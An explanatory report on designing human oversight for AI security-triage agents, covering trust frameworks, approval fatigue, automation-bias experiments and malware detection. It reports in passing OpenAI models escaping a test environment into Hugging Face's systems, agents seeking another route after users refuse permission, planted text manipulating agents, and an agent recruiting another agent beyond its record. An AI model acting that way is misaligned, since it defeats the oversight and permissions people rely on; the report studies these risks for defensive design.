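An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices that it was wrong. If the agent wrongly disconnects an employee's laptop, the employee will call the help desk within minutes. If it wrongly closes an alert about an intruder, an analyst could reopen the alert with one click, but the mistake could last for months because there is no disconnected employee to report it.

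Blast radius depends on the target and on how often the agent repeats the action. Anthropic suggests a quick estimate, scope multiplied by severity. The same command can isolate one laptop, which is an annoyance, or every laptop in the finance department on payroll day, which is itself an incident. A company therefore cannot choose the form of oversight based on the command alone.

Anthropic also wants a person to review any destructive or irreversible decision by an agent that reads untrusted material. A triage agent routinely reads such material, because attackers write part of the logs. Anthropic recommends removing the commands that could cause the worst outcomes from the agent's tools.

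Time and confidence have to be weighed together. Let *p* be the probability that the program on the laptop is hostile, *D* the extra damage an intruder would do while the agent waited for a person, and *W* the cost of acting on a false alarm. If the person would make the right decision, acting at once is better on average when:

p × D > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + D)

In an invented example, waiting for an analyst would let an intruder do $20,000 of damage, and needlessly isolating the laptop would cost $200 in lost work. The agent should then isolate the laptop if *p*, the probability that it is compromised, is above about 1%. Isolation gives people time to make the other decisions, because waiting might cost only $100 once the laptop is off the network. Wiping a harmless machine could destroy $10,000 worth of work and evidence, so the agent would need to be about 99% sure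 the laptop was compromised before wiping its disk.

A company should not follow the 1% figure literally. If every alert had a 1% chance of being real, about 99 of every 100 isolated machines would be harmless, and staff would probably demand that someone switch the agent off. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to shut down a department.

The agent's own estimate of *p* may be wrong too. The confidence that language models report is often inaccurate, and planted text can raise or lower it. It therefore makes sense to involve a person when the agent's confidence is low, but high confidence is only a weak reason to skip an approval that the action would otherwise need.

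The government agencies advise that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. This is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but if an agent whose job is to contain attacks stops, the intruder may stay connected, so the company also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends settling in advance who can authorise emergency actions, such as taking a service offline or replacing a credential, and how fast. It also suggests rehearsing five incidents in the same week, which can show whether a manager who promptly approves one containment request would delay the response when there are five.

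### The four levels of the Agentic Trust Framework

The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework bases the form of oversight on an agent's record. It uses job titles for its levels, on the theory that an agent should earn responsibility as an employee does.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data, analyse it and flag items | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
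| Junior | Recommend actions and carry out approved ones | Approve every action | 4 weeks, with over 95% of recommendations accepted |
| Senior | Carry out approved types of action alone | Receive notice after each action | 8 weeks, with zero critical incidents |
| Principal | Act alone within its domain | Set strategy and handle the cases it escalates | No higher level; any significant incident triggers demotion |

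An agent could reach the top level after 14 weeks. At each promotion it must also pass five gates:

- Performance: accuracy above 95% to become a Senior agent and above 99% to become a Principal, along with minimum levels of availability.
- Security: a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit every time, penetration testing from Senior upwards, and adversarial testing for Principal.
- Business value: agreed measures of success, with a calculation of the return on investment from Senior upwards.
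- Incident record: no critical incidents at the current level.
- Sign-off: approval from the technical and business owners, joined by the security team from Senior upwards and a risk committee for Principal.

The framework does not require adversarial testing until the promotion after Senior, which is too late for a triage agent because a Senior agent already acts without approval. A company should test the agent against planted text before letting analysts rely on any of its verdicts.

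The framework also gives its lowest risk rating to the Intern level, which includes alert triage. But an Intern-level agent that misreads the evidence can keep analysts from seeing a real intrusion, as Anthropic's read-only agent can.

### What the promotion gates measure

The framework describes the 95% threshold in two ways. Its account of the Junior level refers to the share of recommendations that people accept, while its table of gates refers to accuracy. These could be very different numbers. If reviewers accept every correct recommendation, then:

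acceptance = a + (1 − a)(1 − c)

Here *a* is the agent's accuracy and *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch 40% of its errors. Out of 100 recommendations, reviewers accept the 90 correct ones and six of the ten wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 96%, so the agent passes, although about one in 16 of the approved actions is wrong.

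| Agent's accuracy | Share of errors reviewers catch | Acceptance | Above 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 98% | Yes |
| 90% | 40% | 96% | Yes |
| 94% | 100% | 94% | No |

The least accurate agent gets the highest score because its reviewers barely check its work, while the best agent fails because its reviewers are careful. A company that promotes agents based only on acceptance therefore gives the most freedom to the agents it has checked least.

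Having analysts independently judge the same alerts as the AI is a better test than measuring how often they accept its verdicts. Anthropic suggests starting with one detection rule that produces many false alarms, comparing the analysts' verdicts with the AI's for two weeks, and moving on to another rule if they agree often enough.

Even true accuracy can mislead when real intrusions are rare. If five in every 1,000 alerts are real, an agent that recommends closing every alert is right 99.5% of the time. It would meet the accuracy requirement for Principal without finding a single intruder. The company needs to measure separately how many intrusions the agent misses and how many harmless programs it flags.

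The framework sets minimum periods but no minimum number of decisions. If people accept all 20 recommendations an agent makes in four weeks, the true acceptance rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

The incident gate has the same weakness. If each action has an independent chance *r* of causing a critical incident, the chance of 1,000 actions without one is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3%. After 1,000 clean actions, the true rate could therefore still be up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the next 1,000 actions would cause about three critical incidents on average. After 50 clean actions, the upper limit is nearly 6%.

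The record can also look clean because nobody has found the incident yet. Anthropic cites Ponemon Institute research in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. That is longer than the eight weeks a Senior agent must go without a critical incident.

An agent's past performance is also a poor guide to how it will behave after a company replaces the underlying model. Anthropic had an agent that helped staff respond to incidents. It could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents, but could not edit or delete anything. In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause before the person responsible for handling it had arrived, then asked another agent, which could write code changes, to prepare a fix.

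The outcome was good because a person reviewed the fix before it reached production. But nothing in the agent's earlier record had suggested that it would recruit another agent. The review worked because it applied to the code change itself, whichever agent asked for it. For the same reason, a rule that protects the finance laptop should apply to the isolation command, not just the triage agent. A new model should also go through the trial period again.

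### The disagreement over containment

In April 2026, Anthropic advised having models take notes, collect evidence and draft the incident report, while people decide on containment, disclosure and messages to customers. Pomerium quotes the same principle from Anthropic's later Zero Trust guide: "Automate the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions."

The guide's tiers seem to contradict this. Pomerium's summary puts automatic containment at the middle tier, Enterprise. Resilient Cyber reports that this tier includes automatically ending sessions and revoking credentials, and that the Advanced tier adds a full automated response across several systems.

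The two could be consistent if the automatic measures apply to the company's own AI agents. Ending a misbehaving agent's session stops it quickly without locking an employee out. The government agencies recommend a similar measure, automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. However, Resilient Cyber presents the automatic measures as an answer to attacks that move too fast for an analyst working through a queue, which would include attacks on employees' machines.

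The Agentic Trust Framework goes further by letting its Principal agents respond to security incidents on their own. People see only the unusual cases that the agent refers to them. This conflicts with the government agencies' rule that people, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent misled by planted text may not recognize that a case is unusual, and so may not refer it.

Roy and colleagues treat dependence on a human analyst as a limitation of earlier systems. Their Agentic-ZTA revokes certificates and isolates sessions without human approval. In the cloned-certificate demonstration, revocation would probably cut off the genuine drone as well as the one using the copy, which an enemy might want on a battlefield. An operator could have arranged a new certificate for the genuine drone before revoking the old one. The researchers acknowledge that autonomous access control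 can wrongly shut out legitimate users.

The government agencies take the firmest position on human oversight, requiring a person to approve high-impact actions in advance. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, where an error is harmful enough to need a checkpoint. For moderate stakes they suggest approval by several AI agents, and for high stakes they want a person to approve as well.

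The guidance does not draw an exact line between moderate and high impact. Each organisation has to classify its agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Isolating one employee's laptop could reasonably count as moderate, but wiping it could not. The guidance is advisory, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), whose cyber security centre led the May guidance, addressed the subject again in July, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. The agency still said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding them gradually, with approval points for higher-risk activities and ways to halt an agent or reverse its actions. This advice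 is more permissive toward triage agents than the May guidance was.

None of these documents compares the results of containment by people and by software. The argument for automation is mostly about speed, and it is strongest for actions that are urgent and easy to undo. For these, people can decide in advance by writing a narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent isolate a single employee laptop named in an open alert. The rule also has to limit the damage from a wrong verdict.

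### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so supervision with a working stop control could satisfy it.

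These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

Even then, Article 14 probably will not cover the triage agent. The Act treats AI safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, and the European Commission cites fire-alarm control systems in cloud computing centres as an example. But under the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude such tools from the critical-infrastructure category, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

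That exclusion does not cover every security product. The Act has a separate high-risk category for AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. A triage agent could fall into this category if a company also used it to rate how carefully employees behave. Manufacturers may face other rules. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports on a Commission document about AI security components in wireless devices.

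Under Article 14, a company can therefore largely choose its own oversight for a tool that only looks for attacks. Other laws may still apply, including any duty to tell customers about a breach.

### Oversight for the finance laptop

The allocation below is a judgement based on reversibility, blast radius, time and confidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes an analyst is always on duty. A company without night staff would need to rely more on automatic measures that are easy to undo.

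Credentials are the hardest case because they still need urgent action after the laptop is isolated, but revoking them locks the employee out of everything. A company can immediately pause open sessions and require new proof of identity, then give a person a few minutes to decide on full revocation.

| Action | Form of oversight | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | Approval before on finance machines; periodic audit of closed alerts on less sensitive ones | If the agent is wrong, nobody is likely to notice and reopen the alert. Leaving it open for longer costs little. |
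| Isolate the machine | Supervision: the agent acts at once and notifies an analyst, who can reconnect the laptop. Limit of one laptop per alert | Delay helps the intruder, and an analyst can reverse a mistake in minutes. The limit keeps a manipulated agent from shutting down the department. |
| Revoke credentials | Approval before, with sessions paused in the meantime. If nobody answers by the deadline, the system revokes the credentials | The account can reach the payments system, so waiting indefinitely is dangerous. A wrong revocation could stop the employee from running payroll. |
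| Wipe the disk | Approval before, once someone has preserved the evidence. The agent has no wipe command | Nobody can undo it, and it may destroy evidence of what the intruder did. Isolation has already removed most of the urgency. |
| Notify customers | Approval before: a person decides whether to send a notice and approves the wording, though the agent may draft it | The company cannot take the message back. A verdict on one program does not establish whose data the intruder reached or what the law requires. |

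## How often human review catches wrong decisions

The plan for the finance laptop relies on an analyst who can judge the agent's proposals within minutes. Whether anyone can do that depends partly on how many other alerts are waiting. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company records 200,000 security events a day, 20 of them hostile. Its detector flags 95% of the hostile events and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which is its false positive rate. The analysts then receive 19 true alerts and about 200 false ones:

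19 / (19 + 200) ≈ 9%

About one in eleven of the 219 daily alerts is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes 36.5 hours of analyst time a day, or nearly five full shifts. Two analysts working eight hours each would have less than four and a half minutes per alert. One of the twenty hostile events never raises an alert, so even careful review of the alerts cannot catch it.

A detector that found every hostile event would add only one alert to this queue. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, because about half of the remaining alerts would be real and reviewing them all would take 6.5 hours. Companies that cannot reach that rate have a strong reason to let an AI sort the queue first, but analysts then have to judge the AI's verdicts as well as the alerts.

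### Correct and incorrect advice

The most informative experiment comes from Microsoft, which sells the AI agent it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and could open a short explanation of it. A third got the emails with those the agent had classified as malicious first, but did not know that an AI was involved.

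The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each queue: a malicious email labeled harmless and a harmless email labeled malicious, each with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were correct.

| The agent's verdict | The analyst's possible error | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI |
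|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Calling the email harmless | 18% | 12% |
| "Harmless", correct | Calling the email malicious | 35% | 14% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Calling the email malicious | 48% | 54% |
| "Harmless", wrong | Calling the email harmless | 17% | 46% |

The AI's correct "harmless" verdicts prevented many false alarms, but its wrong ones nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed, which is consistent with automation bias. The placement of the emails may also explain part of the increase. Analysts with AI saw the wrongly cleared email late in the queue, among 19 harmless ones, while analysts without AI saw their emails in random order. The third group could help separate the effect of placement from automation bias, but Bono's main comparison leaves it out.

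Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since the rise from 48% to 54% was not statistically significant. Analysts using the agent also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than those without AI. But each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, and each group had just over 50 analysts, so the true effect could plausibly range from a 13-point decrease to a 25-point increase.

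It was reasonable for analysts to rely on the agent. Of the 20 emails it called harmless, they would get about 17 right with its advice and 13 without it. But on these figures, the advice does more harm than good if missing a malicious email is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. In the earlier invented example of the finance laptop, the ratio was 100.

Microsoft's product avoids this problem by closing the emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would probably agree with the agent anyway and that most of the productivity gain comes from the shorter queue. On the original emails, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. Yet the analysts caught 54% of the wrong "harmless" verdicts they reviewed. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm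 88% of those, they find 70% of all malicious emails. Reviewing the emails the agent judged harmless too would raise this to about 81%. Whether that is worth the extra hours depends on how much harm a missed email could do.

#### Triage in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied real alerts at a large university's security operations centre. An AI companion with read-only access gathered evidence and drafted a report, and an analyst decided what to file. Over about three months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose themselves.

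The reviewers reused at least some of the companion's text on 98 tickets (91%) but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%). On 34 tickets, they deleted the action it recommended. They often had information about the university that the companion lacked. For example, it repeatedly gave uncertain assessments of a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

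Nearly all the corrections made the verdict less serious. The published counts imply that analysts made only two verdicts more serious, both from "uncertain", and accepted all 38 "benign" ones. That would be worrying if any of the 38 were wrong, but nobody independently checked them, so the companion may have been right each time.

### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations are meant to help analysts reject bad verdicts, but they can also make those verdicts more convincing. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four presented in each way.

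| What accompanied the advice | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| A written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| A counterfactual: what would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| A confidence bar with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Showing the AI's confidence alone helped least, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details. People read the written rationales fastest, but novices tended to trust them too much. Counterfactuals, such as "this alert would matter less if the address were not on a threat list", took more effort but let people test the AI's reasoning.

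The experiment was small, with 96 decisions for each format, so the gap between the two best formats was about four decisions. It also had no group without AI advice. More importantly, Rajhans does not separate the alerts where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, so better explanations may have helped people reject bad advice or just persuaded them to accept good advice.

Little other evidence exists on stated confidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how such signals change analysts' decisions to escalate an alert. In the Microsoft trial, analysts knew the agent's overall accuracy and still missed nearly half of the wrongly cleared emails. But no group saw the verdicts without that information, so the trial cannot show whether knowing the accuracy helped.

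*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2021 and 2023, outside security, in which explanations could increase overreliance unless they made the answer easier to check. The university analysts also seem to have wanted answers they could check. They were reluctant to accept the AI companion's text summaries of database lookups, even when these were correct, and one repeated every lookup by hand. Analysts used the companion on three tickets in the four weeks before it began attaching screenshots of the original pages, and on 105 in the following two months. The companion's language model could not produce images, so a screenshot was good evidence that the lookup had happened, though not that the companion had interpreted the result correctly.

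### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide the best field data on repeated approvals, because they may ask for permission dozens of times in a session. Their users are mostly programmers, so the figures may not carry over to security analysts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* (2026), a summary of an article Anthropic published in May, reports that users approved about 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

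A careful reviewer can still have a high approval rate if most requests are safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 requests but may still approve all ten harmful ones. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, and points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they review plans more carefully than individual requests. However, users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates do not measure attention in the same way.

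*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A high approval rate is therefore not a reliable sign of trust either, which is another reason to be cautious about the acceptance rates in the Agentic Trust Framework.

To measure reviewers' attention, a test must include requests with a known right answer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

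These results are alarming, but Anthropic published them to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. The drop over a session may be partly because the people who reached 50 requests quickly differed from those who did not.

Evidence also comes from real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups. Because the collection includes only reported problems, it cannot show how often review works.

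### Errors that survive review

The number of mistakes left after review depends on both the AI and the reviewer. With *c* again as the share of wrong proposals the reviewer catches:

errors that survive = wrong proposals × (1 − c)

In the Microsoft trial, reviewers caught about 83% of malicious emails when they judged them without AI, but only 54% when the agent had wrongly called them harmless. If an agent wrongly cleared ten malicious emails, reviewers would miss 1.7 on average at the first rate and 4.6 at the second. An agent that made half as many mistakes would still leave 2.3 missed emails at the second rate. A company could therefore improve its agent and still miss more attacks if its reviewers started deferring to it.

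Repetition lowers the catch rate, *c*, because people stop reading closely. Among Anthropic's testers, it fell from 17% to 5%, which raises the number of dangerous commands reviewers miss from 8.3 to 9.5 out of every ten.

Haste lowers *c* in a different way, by making analysts skip checks. Suppose half of a triage agent's mistakes show up in its own report and the other half only in the network gateway's records. An analyst with time to check both might catch 80% of the mistakes. With four minutes per alert instead of ten, the same analyst might read only the report and catch 40%. Six out of ten wrong proposals would then get through instead of two. These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above varied the time available, so the real effect of haste could be larger or smaller.

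The formula also treats each proposal as a single attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission. If a reviewer catches 83% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance of catching all three of three attempts is 0.83³, or 57%. A reviewer who refuses a harmful request may therefore need to stop the whole task.

### The dispute over human approval

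In 2026, security specialists publicly debated whether to keep requiring human approval. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, reports on a March conference where several executives wanted to rely less on it. Google Cloud's chief operating officer said the time between an intruder's first access and lateral movement had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds, so defenders could not wait for a person. PayPal's security chief said the company already responds to some threats without human involvement when it is certain they are real. Vodafone's security chief wanted people "on the loop", learning from the AI's work instead of reviewing everything.

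Others base the argument on scale. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands, and a column published by SC Media argues that human approval "simply does not scale". ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* goes further and calls the human reviewer of a fast agent a vulnerability, because rubber-stamp approval creates a false sense of security.

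On the other side, Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that securing agents requires human authorisation that a company can verify. Lagonsin (2026), in *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions*, describes a scheme in which routine actions go ahead but a high-risk action triggers a separate message to the person with authority over it. In an example from Yubico and IBM's Kaul, that person receives a request to approve a $500,000 transfer to a named supplier. The person confirms their identity with a hardware key. Yubico makes such keys and so has a commercial interest in the scheme, as Google does in the AI it sells for security work.

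IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports security leaders calling for human oversight at the same August conference where TechTarget's experts wanted to move beyond it. But almost nobody defends having people approve everything. Yubico, for example, says the answer is not "to require humans to approve every action", only those in specified categories. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a person should still have to approve the most serious actions, and what that approval achieves.

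A hardware key proves who approved an action and stops an agent or intruder from faking the approval. This helps with accountability but doesn't raise *c*, because an analyst can touch a key as absent-mindedly as they can click a button.

Speed justifies isolating a laptop without waiting for human approval, but not wiping its disk. Advocates of replacing approval with supervision also offer no measurements of how often supervisors notice bad decisions. ZenML reports that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking permission about twice as often as new users do, but also interrupt it more. This suggests that they are still watching, but it doesn't show whether their interruptions caught mistakes or how many mistakes they missed.

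The stronger evidence supports letting software screen routine requests. Among sessions that Anthropic had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and both groups came from flagged sessions, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. The figures also concern coding, where a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, while a wrong verdict on a security alert may look normal. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

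### Ways to improve review

#### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

If reviewers' attention is limited, a company should reserve it for the decisions that matter most. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets worse with each one. When a screening model sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious request among dozens of harmless ones.

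No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. It shows that more review could make a system less safe, but a company would need to measure its own analysts to know at what point that happens.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well 113 adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these seven unwanted actions. A second group reviewed only ten actions selected by a model, including all seven unwanted ones, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. A third group wrote standing rules first and saw about 11 requests on average, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask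 for approval, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about.

Yan's results show that shortening the list of requests does not automatically make people read it better. They do not rule out a benefit over a full working day, because eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue. In a SOC, the best requests to remove are those that a narrow written rule can settle, such as isolating a single laptop.

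People can also review a whole plan instead of every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems that let people review a plan in advance, change a proposed action or redirect an agent partway through. An analyst could, for instance, approve isolation but remove the credential revocation from the same plan. But planted text can make an agent depart from an approved plan, so the company still needs checks on each action.

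#### Showing what the action would do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that many approval requests contain little more than a one-line command. Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information would help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor report.csv. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the full invoices.

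| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence assembled from them | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

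The fullest version more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the short description, but it doubled the time per decision. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether assembling those facts into a stated consequence helped further, because the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the assembled version did no better than the log, and people approved seven of 30 such requests with each.

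The software that summarizes an action's consequences can also miss violations. It detected 89.2% of them in a separate test, and a reviewer who trusts a clear summary may be less likely to look for the rest. For the finance laptop, a useful request would show that revoking the credentials will stop today's payroll run, which records support the verdict, and how long restoring access would take. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether someone can undo the action.

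#### Planted test cases

A company can estimate *c* by occasionally giving analysts a proposal it knows to be wrong. The Microsoft and Anthropic experiments show how. Bono paired real malicious emails with false verdicts, and Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command did not run when someone approved it. A SOC could take an old intrusion, attach a plausible but false report that it was harmless, and see whether the analysts object.

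A test of how often analysts catch wrong decisions needs a fair number of cases. If analysts catch 16 out of 20, the true share could be from about 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. At ten minutes each, 100 cases take nearly 17 hours of analyst time, which a team could spread over several months. The tests should include wrongly closed alerts, because the Microsoft analysts deferred most on those, and some cases should come late in a shift.

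These experiments used planted cases to measure reviewers and did not test whether regular planting makes them more careful. It might, because hostile cases would no longer be so rare. But if reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases, their scores will rise while real mistakes still get through. Punishing reviewers who fail these tests would also encourage them to reject anything unusual, so a company should track wrong rejections as well.

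#### Two-person approval

Adding a second approver, like adding a second AI model, helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each approver misses 46% of wrong "harmless" verdicts and their errors are independent, both miss 21% of them. Two analysts' errors are unlikely to be fully independent if they see the same misleading report from the same agent.

Anthropic's test gives some indication of how often two checkers miss the same dangerous commands, although its checkers were a person and a classifier. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Adding the human check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

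Two-person approval makes most sense for rare, irreversible actions, such as wiping a disk. The second analyst should decide before seeing the first one's answer, and preferably start from different records. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has checked.

#### Evidence before the AI's verdict

The Microsoft trial also suggests having analysts judge each email before they see the AI agent's verdict. Analysts who worked without the agent's advice caught 83% of the malicious emails that it would have cleared, but they also raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless ones, compared with 14% for analysts who had the advice. Hiding the verdict completely would give up this reduction in false alarms.

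A compromise is to show the analyst the evidence first, record a provisional decision, then reveal the AI's verdict. If the two disagree, the analyst or a colleague reviews the case again. In principle, this keeps the analyst's independent chance of catching an attack the AI missed, while letting the AI correct false alarms. Bono did not test this approach, since participants could not change their answers. Rajhans found that people changed between 12% and 23% of their initial judgements after reading an explanation, so recording a provisional answer does not seem to stop people from changing their minds, though some of those changes may have been from right to wrong.

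The method saves little time because the analyst still has to do most of the investigation. A company with 219 alerts a day could reserve it for proposals to close alerts on sensitive machines. For the finance laptop, the analyst would first see the gateway's connection records and whether the company's software-distribution system had ever sent out the program. They would then write down "harmless", "hostile" or "not sure" before learning that the agent had proposed closing the alert.

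## AI-generated malware and automated detection

Human review starts with an alert. In the finance laptop example, the analyst can judge the unfamiliar program only because the endpoint software flagged it. If the program's author had used AI to make it look ordinary, the software might have raised no alert, and neither the triage agent nor the analyst would have reviewed it.

AI-generated malware is malicious software whose code an AI model wrote, wholly or partly. Discussions of it often mix up three developments that cause different problems for detectors:

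- Malware written with AI help: someone uses a model to write a new program, but the finished program contains no AI.
- Existing malware that AI rewrites: the code looks different but does the same thing as before.
- Model-calling malware: the program queries an AI model while it runs, to produce code or choose its next step.

### Four ways to detect malware

Endpoint-detection products usually combine several methods, including signature matching. A signature is a pattern from known malware, such as the fingerprint of a whole file or a distinctive stretch of code. Signatures are fast and rarely flag harmless files, but they work only on malware that somebody has already analysed. A changed file no longer matches its old fingerprint, though it may still match a signature for a stretch of code.

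A learned classifier is a machine-learning model trained on large numbers of harmless and malicious files. It scores a new file on features such as its structure, the system functions it uses and how random its contents look. It can often recognise a new variant of known malware, but it is less reliable on files unlike any in its training data.

Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does as it runs. It can detect ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, because ransomware has to overwrite many files whatever its code looks like. However, the monitor can react only after the program has started.

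Cloud reputation draws on what the vendor knows about files and websites from all its customers. The vendor's servers can provide information on how common a file is, who signed it and what it did in a sandbox. A new file has no history, but a company can't block everything unfamiliar, because that would block its own new tools.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case in which some of these methods caught what others missed. A program called Recipe Lister posed as a recipe finder and carried a hidden backdoor. It had a genuine code-signing certificate, since revoked, so it initially passed checks on the file. Other checks then showed that few machines in the organisation had software from that signer, and that the file's contents were almost perfectly random, a sign of hidden or compressed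 code. A sandbox test in the cloud confirmed that the program was malicious and triggered the block. The program reached more than 50 organisations, but Unit 42 reports that it never ran successfully on a protected machine.

As with two AI reviewers, combining detection methods helps most when they make different mistakes. In an invented example, signatures catch 60% of malware, behaviour monitoring catches 80%, and their errors are independent, so 8% gets past both. If AI rewriting cuts the signatures' share to 10%, 18% gets past both. A smaller decline in behaviour monitoring, from 80% to 50%, would instead raise it to 20%. Real methods miss some of the same malware, so the true figures would be worse. Still, the effect of AI on detection depends largely on whether it changes what malware does as well as how it looks.

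| Kind of malware | What AI changes | Methods it strains most | Why | What defenders can still detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written with AI help | How fast and cheaply someone can produce new programs | Signatures and cloud reputation | A new program matches no known pattern and has no history | Familiar behaviour |
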